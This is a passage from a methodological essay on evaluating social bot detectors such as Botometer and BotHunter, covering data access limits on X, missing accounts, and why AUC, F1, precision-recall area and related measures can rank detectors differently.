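X also caps the number of posts that customers who pay per item can retrieve each month. The cap was 2 million in X's *How billing works*, and Xpoz reports that X has since raised it to 3 million. At 200 posts per account, 3 million posts would cover 15,000 accounts a month, about a third of what a free key could once handle in a day. BotHunter's Tier 3 would reach the cap after about 30 accounts. Anyone who needs more must negotiate an enterprise contract. Most evaluators who want to include graph detectors will therefore have to use datasets that already contain the links, such as TwiBot-22.

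X charges again for a post fetched on a later day, so it pays to save everything the first time.

### Separating the method from the data

Comparing tools with unequal inputs mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the extra data. The experiment behind BotometerLite comes close to separating the two. Yang and colleagues (2019) took the eight datasets used to train the Botometer of the time and trained a random forest on every combination that included both bots and humans, using only 20 profile features. Of the 255 possible combinations, eight contain only bots or only humans, which leaves 247 models.

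The researchers tested each model by cross-validation and on four datasets that none of the models had trained on. They also measured how well each model's scores agreed with Botometer's on 100,000 random accounts. They ranked the models on each of these six tests and chose the one with the lowest product of ranks. This model, M196, had trained on five of the eight datasets, whereas M246, like Botometer, had trained on all eight.

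| AUC | Botometer: all data, eight training sets | M246: profiles only, eight training sets | M196: profiles only, five training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| botwiki-verified | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| midterm-18 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| gilani-17 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| cresci-rtbust | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Cross-validation | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Botometer and M246 were trained on the same datasets, so the difference in their AUCs is a reasonable estimate of how much tweets and mentions help. Tweets and mentions added 0.13 to the AUC on midterm-18 and 0.14 on cresci-rtbust, but only 0.01 on botwiki-verified and 0.03 on gilani-17. M196 and M246 used the same features, so the difference in their AUCs, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.16, comes from the choice of training data.

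Tweets helped a good deal on midterm-18, but better training data helped even more, so someone who saw only the results for Botometer and M196 might conclude that tweets are no help there. On cresci-rtbust, careful selection of training data did not make up for the missing tweets, probably because the timing of retweets is what reveals those bots.

M196's results are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the four test datasets to choose it. With 247 candidates, the winner was probably helped by luck. Even so, none of the 247 models beat Botometer on all four datasets.

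The public versions of Botometer and BotometerLite are harder to compare. CNetS's *Botometer V4* explains that their scores differ because the two tools use different features, algorithms and training data. A gap in AUC between them therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection in the era of large language models*, trained the same type of model, a random forest, on different sets of features for the 2,432 GitHub accounts mentioned in the previous section.

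| Features | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 "behavioral" features | 0.977 | 0.910 |
| 12 content features | 0.830 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.981 | 0.915 |

The study's behavioral features are profile data, such as the account's age, its follower count and the number of digits in its name. Its content features come from the profile description and a single post. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that what an account writes hardly matters, and the study does not show how much 200 posts would add to a profile.

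The dataset also makes profiles look unusually informative. In it, 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots had a verified badge. The average of the logged follower counts corresponds to about 9,800 followers for a human and 175 for a bot. A detector could do well here by separating prominent people from obscure accounts. The most important feature was the account's age. Yang and colleagues (2019) had left it out of their models because it partly reflects when researchers collected the data, and they found that including it made the models less accurate.

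Katyal also tested what might happen if bot operators used language models to disguise their posts. Removing surplus links, hashtags and capital letters from the bots' posts lowered the content detector's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. Replacing the detector's feature values with values drawn from humans lowered it to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The behavioral detector's AUC stayed at 0.981 because that detector doesn't use the posts. The test didn't use a language model, and Katyal acknowledges that operators can also get around profile features by buying old accounts. The results are still a good reason to be cautious about old estimates of how much posts help detect bots.

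### How many posts a score needs

Two tools that both read posts may still get different numbers of posts from the same account. The best evidence on how much this matters concerns BotHunter. In *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores*, Ng, Robertson and Carley (2021) followed 5,000 Twitter accounts for 150 days and recalculated their scores as more tweets came in. They recommended at least 20 to 50 tweets per account. *Stabilizing a Supervised Bot Detection Algorithm* (Ng, 2022), a later summary of the work, describes at least 400 as ideal.

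The two recommendations differ because they use different standards for stability. According to Ng, 20 tweets or 10 days of data are enough for the label to stay mostly the same, and 40 tweets or 20 days are enough for a reasonably consistent score. After 400 tweets or 100 days, the score hardly changes. The 2021 paper also found that scores levelled off at around 400 tweets, but the remaining change was only about 0.01, which would rarely change an account's label from bot to human or the reverse.

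For F1, 20 tweets may be enough. An evaluator who wants to report AUC should aim for at least 40, because even a 0.01 change in score can reverse the order of two accounts with nearly equal scores, though swaps this small are unlikely to change AUC much.

The researchers measured whether BotHunter's scores were consistent but didn't check them against known bots and humans, so the scores could still be consistently wrong after 20 tweets. Other detectors may need more tweets. The simplest precaution is to give every tool the same posts, for example the latest 200 before a fixed date.

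The date matters because timelines change. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer found that the Botometer score of an account posting about 16 tweets a week fluctuated between September 2020 and November 2021. At that rate, 200 tweets cover about three months, so two detectors that scored the account six months apart would have used entirely different tweets.

Language can also make inputs unequal. Botometer's features for wording and sentiment assume English and become meaningless for other languages. Botometer also provides a language-independent score, but a different classifier produces it, and Yang and colleagues advise against mixing the two. For a collection in several languages, an evaluator could use the language-independent score for every account or report the English accounts separately.

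### Accounts that disappear or change

An evaluator can't read posts from some accounts because X has suspended them, their owners have protected them so that only approved followers see the posts, or they have never posted. BotometerLite can still score these accounts if the evaluator has saved their profiles, but a detector that needs a timeline cannot. Leaving these accounts out changes the set of accounts on which the detectors are compared.

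A dataset can lose many of its accounts. Cresci-rtbust originally had about 1,000 labelled accounts, but only 693 remained when Yang and colleagues (2019) counted them. They also counted 42,446 bots in midterm-18, but *Botometer 101* lists 7,459 humans and no bots from that dataset in the training data for Botometer version 4. The bots are probably missing because Twitter had suspended most of them after the 2018 elections, and version 4 needs recent tweets.

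The accounts that disappear are not a random sample. In Ng's collection, 13.6% of the 5,000 accounts were suspended within six months, and BotHunter had classed 60% of those as bots. If the platform mainly removes obvious bots, the remaining bots are harder to detect and every tool's AUC will tend to fall. F1 will also fall because bots make up a smaller share of the accounts.

Silent accounts have the opposite effect, because they are often the hardest to classify. When Katyal divided the test accounts into quarters by number of posts, the behavioral detector had an AUC of 0.957 on the least active quarter and 0.996 on the second most active. The content detector's AUCs on the same quarters were 0.782 and 0.909. Leaving out quiet accounts therefore makes the test easier, especially for detectors that rely on text. Some of these accounts may be permanently unavailable. Elon Musk announced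 in May 2023 that Twitter was purging accounts with no activity for several years, according to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites.

An account that still exists may no longer match its label. Its owner may have sold it, or it may have gained thousands of followers since it was labelled. The platform can also change what a feature means. Anyone has been able to buy a verified badge since late 2022, so a detector that learned to treat the badge as a sign of a human will misread newer profiles. In 2019 Twitter began reporting the location-sharing setting as "false" for everyone, which removed a useful clue. Evaluators should use the profile and posts saved when the account was labelled. If they have to download an account again, they should record the date and check a sample of the labels.

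### Access to Botometer in late 2026

Botometer X provides past scores based on data collected before June 2023, according to the documentation for the *botometer* package from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Users send a list of account names or ID numbers and do not need an X developer account. Each score comes with the date it was calculated.

Botometer X scores come from the BotometerLite model, which reads only profiles. A paper that reports them as "Botometer" scores has therefore tested BotometerLite, and version 4's AUC of 0.99 is not evidence of how well that model works. Accounts created after the cutoff have no score, so most tests on recent bots driven by language models can't use Botometer X. For an account labelled in 2018, the score may be based on its profile five years later.

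An evaluator with saved timelines may be able to get scores from them. According to the catalogue entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, users can also calculate new scores from data they provide. The evaluator should first try this on a few accounts and find out which model produces the scores. OSoMe (2026) announced updates to its public tools on October 28, so the current documentation is also worth checking. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* lists two related tools, BotAmp and BotSlayer, as unavailable.

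A fair test of the full Botometer on old accounts is probably impossible without saved data, so Katyal left it out of the comparison. BotometerLite is easier to replace, because an evaluator can train a similar model on saved profiles using the 20 features that Yang and colleagues (2019) published.

The EU's Digital Services Act may eventually improve access to data by requiring large platforms to share it with researchers, though Yang and colleagues (2024) were unsure how well this would work in practice. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) still describes growing barriers to access.

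### Three fair designs

An evaluator can deal with unequal inputs and missing accounts in three ways, each of which answers a different question.

| Design | Accounts | Data for each tool | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inputs | Those with complete data | The same | Which method makes the best use of these data? |
| Full inputs | Those with complete data | Everything the tool can use | Which tool is most accurate, and is it worth the cost? |
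| All accounts | Every labelled account | Whatever is available | Which tool works best on the collection as it is? |

Equal inputs suit researchers who are developing a new method. Ideally, they also train every detector on the same accounts, as with Botometer and M246, because otherwise differences in training data could explain the result. However, equal inputs may put a detector built for richer data at a disadvantage, and they are often impossible with a finished tool whose inputs the evaluator cannot control.

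Giving each detector its full inputs suits someone choosing a tool, who has little reason to care whether the best score comes from a better method or from more data. The cost of the data should appear next to the score. At October 2026 prices, the profiles of the 2,503 accounts in gilani-17 would cost about $25, and 200 posts from each account would add about $2,500. Botometer, which uses the posts, had an AUC of 0.67 on this dataset, and M196, which uses only profiles, had 0.68, so buying the posts would have been a waste of money. For the 693 accounts in cresci-rtbust, the profiles would cost about $7 and the posts about $690 more, but Botometer's AUC was 0.11 higher than M196's. A later section makes this kind of comparison between tools with over 1,000, 19 and 3 features.

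The all-accounts design suits someone who needs to clean or study a whole collection, including accounts that some tools cannot score. The evaluator should choose a rule for handling those accounts before seeing the results. The report should also give each tool's coverage, the share of bots and of humans that it could score.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose a collection has 100 bots and 100 humans. Posts are available for 60 of the bots and 90 of the humans. Detector A gives no score without posts. Detector B uses posts when it has them and otherwise relies on the profile.

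On the 150 accounts with posts, both detectors get the same data. A flags 54 of the 60 bots and B flags 48, and each wrongly flags 9 of the 90 humans. A's F1 is therefore 0.88 and B's is 0.82. If A's AUC is 0.95 and B's is 0.90, A is better by both measures.

Adding the other 50 accounts to the comparison brings in 40 bots and 10 humans. B flags 28 of these bots and 2 of the humans. A cannot score any of the 50, so the evaluator needs a rule for unscored accounts. Someone removing bots from a dataset would leave an unscored account in, which amounts to calling it human. For AUC, the equivalent is to give all the unscored accounts the same score, lower than that of any scored account.

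| Accounts and rule | A: AUC | A: F1 | B: AUC | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 accounts with posts | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| All 200, unscored accounts called human | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| All 200, unscored accounts called bots | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

With this rule, B is well ahead. A now misses 46 bots, 40 of them because it had nothing to read. Its AUC falls even further than its F1. The 100 bots and 100 humans make 10,000 pairs, and A gets all 3,600 pairs of an unscored bot and a scored human wrong. (B's AUC assumes that it correctly orders 80% of the pairs that include an account without posts.)

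Counting the unscored accounts as bots puts A ahead again, because most of them are bots in this collection. This rule might be reasonable if the accounts are missing because X suspended them, but then A is getting credit for X's work. If most of the missing accounts belonged to people who had protected their posts, the rule would wrongly label all those people as bots.

The evaluator could also use A for accounts with posts and B for accounts without. This combination flags 82 of the 100 bots and 11 humans, so its F1 is 0.85, compared with 0.81 for B alone. It also avoids guessing about the accounts that have no posts. Its AUC is harder to calculate, because a score of 0.6 from A may not mean the same as a score of 0.6 from B. The evaluator would first have to calibrate both detectors on similar accounts.

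## Why AUC and F1 can put detectors in different orders

AUC can rank one detector higher while F1 ranks the other higher, even when both detectors score the same accounts from the same data and the labels are correct. This can happen because the detectors' scores are on different scales, because their ROC curves cross, or because bots are so rare that most detections are false alarms even at a low false positive rate. An evaluator needs to know which cause applies, because a better threshold solves the first problem but not necessarily the others.

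### Scores on different scales

The detector in the ten-account example had an AUC of 0.875 and, at a threshold of 0.5, an F1 of 0.75. Suppose a second detector gives the same four bots scores of 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.40, and gives all six humans scores below 0.36. Every bot outscores every human, so its AUC is 1. But no account reaches 0.5, so the detector flags none of them. It has no true positives, no false positives and four false negatives, so its F1 is 0/(0 + 0 + 4) = 0.

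| | AUC | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at its best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.86 (at 0.7) |
| Second detector | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 (at 0.4) |

The second detector separates bots from humans perfectly, and only the threshold makes it look useless.

Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, including Platt scaling, leaves AUC the same. *LxCIM*, a 2025 paper on rank-based measures, notes that all such measures have this property. F1 at a fixed threshold can change, because rescaling can move scores across the threshold. For example, adding 0.1 to all of the second detector's scores would raise its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from 0 to 1.

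Detectors' probability scales can easily differ. Botometer, for example, calculates its complete automation probability using an assumed bot prevalence of 15%. If it used 50% instead, every probability would be higher but the accounts would stay in the same order. An account with a probability of 0.5 under the first assumption would have 0.85 under the second, so a threshold of 0.5 would be much stricter under the first.

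*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant has an AUC of 0.91, and doctors often use a threshold of 10% when deciding on more extensive surgery. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no patient could have a probability above 1%, so nobody would reach the threshold.

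*Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports a similar result with real models. One model had an AUC of 0.940 but a macro F1 of only 0.385 at a threshold of 0.5. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with each class as the positive class. The model's macro F1 rose to 0.867 with a threshold chosen on separate validation data. Another model made no positive predictions at 0.5, yet its macro F1 was 0.354, all from the negative class. A bot detector that flags nobody could get a similar macro F1, so a reader should check which kind of F1 a paper reports.

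When a detector has a high AUC but a very low F1, the threshold is therefore the first thing to check. Comparing one tool at a well-chosen threshold with another at its default is also unfair.

### ROC curves that cross

Better thresholds do not settle every disagreement. Suppose two tools rank the same 4 bots and 16 humans from most to least bot-like.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking from the top | 2 humans, 4 bots, 14 humans | 3 bots, 12 humans, 1 bot, 4 humans |
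| Pairs in the right order | 4 × 14 = 56 of 64 | 3 × 16 + 4 = 52 of 64 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.8125 |
| Best place to stop flagging | After the top 6 | After the top 3 |
| True positives, false positives, false negatives | 4, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Best F1 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/7 = 0.857 |

Tool A has the higher AUC and tool B has the higher F1, even with each tool at its best threshold. Tool B gets 12 pairs wrong because its lowest-ranked bot is below 12 humans. However, F1 doesn't depend on how far below the threshold a bot ranks. Tool B's AUC would be 0.97 if that bot ranked sixth and 0.75 if it ranked last, but its best F1 would be 0.857 in both cases.

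Each tool's ROC curve is higher in a different part of the range. Tool B's curve rises straight to a true positive rate of 0.75. Tool A's stays at 0 until the tool has flagged two humans as bots, at a false positive rate of 0.125, then rises to 1 and crosses tool B's curve. Tool B's lead on the left covers an area of 0.125 × 0.75, or about 0.09. Tool A's lead in the middle is a smaller gap over a much wider range, and covers 0.625 × 0.25, or about 0.16, so its AUC is higher by about 0.06. But tool B gets its best F1 at the left edge, where its curve is higher.

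ROC curves often cross. Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance* that researchers usually compare classifiers of similar quality, whose curves are unlikely to stay in the same order throughout. In a 1998 experiment that Hand cites, a single classifier had the highest curve at every point on only one of ten datasets. When curves cross, the classifier with the higher AUC may be worse at almost every threshold anyone would use.

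### The share of bots

F1 also depends on how many humans there are for each bot. Suppose there are N accounts. The detector correctly flags πTN bots, misses π(1 − T)N and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN humans. Putting these counts into the formula for F1 and cancelling N gives:

F1 = 2πT / (2πT + π(1 − T) + (1 − π)F) = 2πT / (π(1 + T) + (1 − π)F)

For the ten accounts, with π = 0.4, T = 0.75 and F = 1/6, this is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, as before. Dividing the top and bottom by π makes the effect of prevalence easier to see:

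F1 = 2T / (1 + T + kF), where k = (1 − π)/π

Here k is the number of humans per bot, and it multiplies the false positive rate. k is 1 when half the accounts are bots and 99 when 1% are, so a false positive rate that hardly matters in the first case can dominate the result in the second.

Suppose tool C catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans, and tool D catches 60% of bots but flags only 1% of humans.

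| Share of bots | Humans per bot | Tool C: F1 | Tool D: F1 | Flagging everyone: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 26% | 2.8 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 11% | 8.5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

If the tools return only labels, AUC is the average of the true positive rate and the specificity. Tool C then has an AUC of 0.90 and tool D 0.795, whatever the share of bots. When 1% of accounts are bots, tool C still has the higher AUC, but tool D has a much higher F1. Among 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them bots, tool C would catch 900 bots and wrongly flag 9,900 humans.

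Setting the two F1 formulas equal gives the point at which the order changes:

k = (T_C − T_D) / (T_D × F_C − T_C × F_D) = 0.30/0.051 = 5.9 humans per bot

That corresponds to 14.5% bots. The 2017 estimate for Twitter was between 9% and 15%, so either tool could have the higher F1 within that range.

The 26% row matches the botwiki bots combined with the verified accounts, and the 11% row matches the same bots combined with the celebrity accounts. By F1, tool C ranks first with the verified accounts and tool D ranks first with the celebrities. This assumes that each tool's error rates are the same for both groups of humans. If they differ, as they may in practice, AUC would change too.

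Tools C and D could be the same detector at two thresholds. Their AUCs would then be identical, and prevalence would determine which threshold gives the higher F1. Prevalence also affects how tools A and B rank by F1. If more than about 27% of the accounts were bots and the ROC curves stayed the same, tool A would have the higher maximum F1 as well as the higher AUC.

*Beyond the Fold*, a 2026 study of software that recognizes facial muscle movements, measured how much AUC and F1 vary depending on which people are in the test data. The share of positive examples changed from one split to the next. F1 varied more than AUC for most movements, and nearly three times as much for one. According to the study, a reported F1 gain of 0.01 or 0.02 may reflect only this kind of variation.

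AUC can vary widely by chance when one class is very small. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, tested random predictions with between 1% and 99% positive cases. AUC averaged 0.5 at every balance, but at extreme balances a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance. F1 usually stayed within 0.05 of its average. The proportion of bots therefore doesn't shift AUC on average, but an AUC based on only a handful of bots may depend heavily on chance.

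### Flagging everyone as a baseline

A detector that flags every account has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 1. With T = F = 1, the F1 formula becomes:

F1 = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π/(1 + π)

The last column of the table above shows the F1 of this flag-all baseline. It is 0.67 when half the accounts are bots and 0.91 in midterm-18, where 84% are bots. The baseline's AUC is always 0.5, because every account gets the same score and every pair is a tie.

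Flagging every account also gives the highest F1 that random guessing can be expected to achieve. If a detector flags a share q of accounts at random, T and F are both q, and in a large sample F1 is 2πq/(π + q), which rises with q. A detector with an F1 below this baseline isn't necessarily useless, because its threshold may be too high.

Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025), in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, report that a method called SybilWalk had a recall of 1, a precision of 0.50, an F1 of 0.67 and an AUC of 0.50 on MGTAB. In effect, it matched the baseline of flagging everyone. Its F1 was higher than that of another method, Ising (0.53), but its AUC was lower (0.50 against 0.54). Neither method was much use, but a reader who saw only the F1 scores might think SybilWalk was clearly better.

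The same paper tests 30 patterns of links between three accounts, using each pattern on its own to detect bots. On TwiBot-20, where 59% of the accounts are bots, 21 of the 30 patterns had an F1 of about 0.74, which is also the score for flagging every account. These 21 patterns had a recall of at least 0.997 and a precision of about 0.59, so they flagged nearly every account.

### When the two measures must agree

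If one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's and each detector uses its best threshold for F1, AUC and F1 cannot rank the detectors in opposite orders. AUC is the area under the curve, so the detector with the higher curve has an AUC at least as high as the other's. Its best F1 is also at least as high. At the false positive rate where the other detector reaches its best F1, the one with the higher curve catches at least as many bots, and F1 rises with T when F and π are fixed.

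This is true whatever the share of bots, as long as both detectors score the same accounts. The two detectors may still have the same best F1 when one has a higher AUC.

The rule helps to diagnose a disagreement between AUC and F1. If the two measures rank the tools in the same order once each tool has its best threshold, the original thresholds caused the disagreement. If the orders are still opposite, the curves must cross, and the evaluator should look at which part of the plot matters for the intended use. Curves can also cross without causing a disagreement, as with tools A and B, which AUC and F1 rank in the same order when bots are common enough.

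### Hand's objection to AUC

Hand argues that using AUC involves a hidden choice about how serious false positives are relative to false negatives, and that this choice differs from one classifier to another. AUC may therefore be less neutral than it seems, even though nobody has to choose a threshold.

Let c be the cost of missing a bot and 1 − c the cost of flagging a human. The average cost per account at a given threshold is then:

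loss = cπ(1 − T) + (1 − c)(1 − π)F

Someone who knew c could minimize the loss by setting the threshold at the score where the share of humans among accounts with that score equals c. If the two errors are equally serious, c is 0.5 and the best threshold is the score at which half the accounts with that score are human. Someone who doesn't know c can average the lowest losses for all its possible values, giving more weight to the likelier values.

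Hand proved that AUC amounts to an average of this kind. For a smooth ROC curve without dents:

average lowest loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

These weights depend on the detector being measured. Each score is the best threshold for some value of c, and that value gets more weight if the detector assigns that score to more accounts. If a detector assigns many accounts a score at which half of them are human, AUC puts a lot of weight on the case where the two errors are equally serious. It puts little weight on that case for a detector that rarely assigns such a score. In one of Hand's examples, two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.75, but the weight on equally serious errors is about 0.7 for one and zero for the other.

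Hand calls this incoherent. The harm of flagging a human depends on what happens to that person's account, not on which detector made the mistake. Hand likens using AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default gives most weight to cases where the two kinds of error are about equally serious, and very little to cases where one is far worse than the other. The H measure can rank classifiers differently from AUC. On a small set of bank customers, one classifier had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, while another had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. Both were poor classifiers with similar results, so the example shows that reversals are possible but gives little evidence of how often they occur.

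Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's conclusion depends on users always choosing the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. They imagine instead a user who picks an account at random and uses its score as the threshold, regardless of costs. If all costs are equally likely and the two classes have equal weight, then:

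expected loss = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

The rule for choosing thresholds and the weights on costs are now the same for every classifier, so Hand's objection no longer applies. Tools A and B both rank the same 20 accounts, so there are 21 places to stop flagging, including before the first account and after the last. The mean of the true positive rate and the specificity, averaged over all 21 places, is 0.68 for tool A and 0.65 for tool B, so this average ranks the tools in the same order as AUC.

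The reply shows that AUC can be consistent, but it imagines a user who takes the threshold from a random account, which is a strange way to choose one. This user is as likely to flag more than half of the collection as less than half, and hardly anyone would want to flag more than half if only 10% of the accounts were bots. For people who choose their thresholds well, Flach and colleagues recommend another measure, the area under the cost curve, and show that H is a variant of it.

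Both sides can accept that AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate bots from humans, because the chance that a random bot outscores a random human doesn't depend on any assumption about how serious each kind of error is. They disagree about whether AUC also measures how good the resulting labels will be. Hand is right that it can be misleading about the labels, since much of a detector's AUC may come from thresholds that nobody would use.

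### What F1 leaves out

F1 has a different limitation, because its formula leaves out the humans whom a detector correctly clears. If the detector in the ten-account example had correctly cleared another 4,995 humans, its false positive rate would have fallen from 17% to 0.02%, but its F1 would still be 0.75.

In the formula, F1 depends on both the false positive rate and the number of humans per bot, but here the changes in the two cancel out. The number of humans per bot rises from 1.5 to about 1,250, the false positive rate falls in the same proportion, and their product stays at 0.25.

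The correctly cleared humans can be ignored if the only question is how accurate and complete a list of flagged accounts is. Finding out how likely an ordinary user is to be wrongly flagged also requires the false positive rate, which takes them into account. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four cells of the table in a single measure. On its usual scale from −1 to 1, it would rise from 0.58 to 0.75 in this example. Hermary and colleagues note that it is less intuitive and can be unstable when one class is very rare.

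Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two standards and found that F1 was the only one that met neither. The first standard is that a model with the correct probabilities should do at least as well, on average, as any other model. F1 can fail this test. Suppose 40% of a large group of indistinguishable accounts are bots. A detector with the correct probabilities gives each account a score of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags none of them and has an F1 of 0. A detector that wrongly gives every account a score of 0.6 flags them all and has an F1 of 0.57.

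The second standard is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the harm that errors do. F1 does neither. Its formula gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, which amounts to a judgement about their relative harm, but nobody has derived that judgement from the harm each error actually does. Van Calster and colleagues write about medicine, where a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary test. In bot detection the relative harm is often less clear, but giving both errors equal weight is still a choice.

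### The area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Like AUC, the area under this curve can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but it depends on prevalence because precision does. A common estimate of the area is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values calculated at each bot's position in the ranking.

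For tool A, the bots rank third to sixth, so the precisions are 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 and 4/6, and their average is 0.53. For tool B, the precision is 1 at each of the first three bots and 4/16 at the last, which ranks 16th, so the average is 0.81. Average precision therefore ranks tool B higher, as F1 does, and by a wide margin. If there were ten times as many humans at each point in the rankings, both AUCs would stay the same, but average precision would fall to 0.11 for tool A and 0.76 for tool B.

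Davis and Goadrich showed in 2006 that one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. This is because a lower false positive rate at the same recall means higher precision. Ranking two detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve can therefore reverse their order by AUC only if their ROC curves cross.

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when positive cases are rare. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUC for such data because a small false positive rate can still produce many false positives, as it does for tool C. *VAE-Inf* (2026) calls AUC potentially misleading when classes are severely imbalanced and cites a 2015 paper that recommends the precision-recall area instead.

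McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this advice. They express both measures in terms of the false positive rate at a threshold set to each bot's score:

AUC = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (F / share of all accounts flagged)

The averages are over all the bots. Average precision gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, because it divides by the share of accounts flagged so far, which is small there, while AUC gives all mistakes the same weight. Swapping the human in second place in tool A's ranking with the bot just below it would put one more pair in the right order and raise AUC by 1/64. So would swapping tool B's last bot with the human just above it. But the first swap would add 0.042 to average precision and the second only 0.004.

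McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter, and that the rarity of positive cases alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area. The precision-recall area suits someone who will act only on the highest scores and for whom false positives are especially harmful. They recommend AUC when missing a positive case is the worse error, or when nobody knows how people will use the scores.

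They also found that the common advice has weak support. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The paper most often wrongly cited, apparently Davis and Goadrich's, argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative when classes are imbalanced, but not that researchers should rank models by the area under it.

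When a collection includes groups with different shares of bots, choosing a detector by precision-recall area can also favour the groups with more bots. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positive cases, repeatedly made small random changes to the scores, and kept those that most improved one of the measures. Selecting by AUC improved the scores for both groups, while selecting by precision-recall area improved them for the group with more positive cases and made them worse for the other. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positive cases, but the pattern grew stronger as the shares moved apart. If bots were more common among English-language accounts than among Welsh ones, choosing by precision-recall area could therefore favour a detector that works well in English at the expense of Welsh.

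Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUC, arguing that it is not misleading when the positive class is rare, because it measures separation and was never meant to reflect precision or the consequences of errors. That is fair, but people do misread it. An AUC of 0.90 sounds excellent, and few readers would guess that when 1% of accounts are bots, only 8% of the accounts tool C flags are bots. Reporting precision next to AUC would prevent this misunderstanding without replacing AUC.

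The choice of measure often affects which models rank highest. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared models on 48 biomedical datasets and checked how many of the three best by AUC were also among the three best by other measures. The median overlap was two models for precision-recall area, but only one for the Brier score and log loss, which assess the probabilities themselves.

### Partial AUC and other ways to limit the thresholds

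A more direct way to ignore irrelevant thresholds is to measure only part of the area under the ROC curve. This partial AUC usually covers false positive rates from 0 up to some limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average true positive rate over that range.

With a limit of 0.125, the average is 0 for tool A and 0.75 for tool B, the opposite of their order by AUC. With a limit of 0.5, both tools average 0.75. With any higher limit, tool A has the higher average. Someone who picked the limit after seeing the curves could therefore put either tool first.

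Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUC even when the researcher picks the limit beforehand. They argue that no false positive rate is tolerable in itself, because the consequences depend on prevalence and on how many positive cases the model finds. Among 100,000 accounts, a 5% limit allows up to 2,500 wrongly flagged humans if half the accounts are bots, and up to 4,950 if 1% are, which is almost five times the total number of bots. An evaluator who uses partial AUC should therefore set the limit from the expected prevalence and the number of false positives the project can accept.

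Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, suggest another compromise between using one threshold and using all of them. They reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most relied on a fixed threshold or on the top-ranked cases. They recommend a version of the Brier score restricted to a plausible range of thresholds. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a bot, 0 for a human).

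Unlike AUC, the Brier score penalises badly scaled scores. The second detector in the ten-account example would not look perfect by this measure, because it gives some bots a probability of only about 0.4. This penalty is useful if users will read the scores as probabilities. But many bot scores were never meant as probabilities, and an evaluator would have to calibrate them first. Otherwise a detector that ranks accounts very well could get a worse Brier score than one that ranks them less well, just because its developers used a different scale.

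## Setting the threshold before computing F1

A tool's F1 depends on its threshold, so the way evaluators set thresholds can change which tool ranks higher. Some researchers copy a value from earlier studies. Others search for the threshold with the highest F1, cap the false positive rate, or calculate a threshold from the harm that each kind of error does.

### Conventional values

The most common conventional threshold is 0.5. *Social Bots' Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* uses it for Botometer because previous studies did, and *BotSSCL* (Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2024) cites several more papers that use it. Many other thresholds are also in use. According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Keller and Klinger used 0.76 in a study of the followers of German parties, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.25 in a study of reactions to mass shootings.

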